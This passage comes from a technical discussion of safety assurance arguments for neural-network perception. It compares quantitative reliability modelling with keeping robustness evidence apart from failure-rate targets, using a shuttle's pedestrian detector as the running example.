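Published work has similar gaps. Kläs and colleagues examined a toolkit for arguing the quality of neural networks. The toolkit connects several measurements to a quantitative claim, but they found no explanation of why the measurements together imply that claim. Herd, Zacchi and Burton write that it is not always clear how much risk an assurance argument has addressed, and that the answer often relies on expert judgement.

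Inventing a number could be worse than giving none. The developer might assume that a 30-point gain in robust accuracy means 30 per cent fewer missed pedestrians, and lower the shuttle's estimated death rate from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Anyone who later used the new figure could not tell that part of it was a guess. A separate claim about robustness at least makes it obvious that there is no number. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) suggests that in such cases developers should make themselves as certain as they reasonably can, a principle that resembles the one on reasonably practicable risk.

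Dong and colleagues give numbers more weight, building their assurance case around quantitative safety requirements and using their reliability model to turn robustness test results into an error rate. This answers the objection that robustness evidence gives no failure rate, but only if developers know the operational profile and the tested changes resemble those that will occur in the camera's images.

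For a developer who doesn't have that information, the separation that Kläs and colleagues propose is the safest option. A robustness score can't loosen the failure-rate target, so an unfounded assumption about its benefit can't make the system seem safer than it is. The drawback is that real improvements in robustness don't count until a test of the failure rate detects them. Robustness tests can still help developers decide what to measure. If the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians when the contrast of stored images falls slightly, the developer should measure its miss rate at dusk and can use that rate in the calculation.
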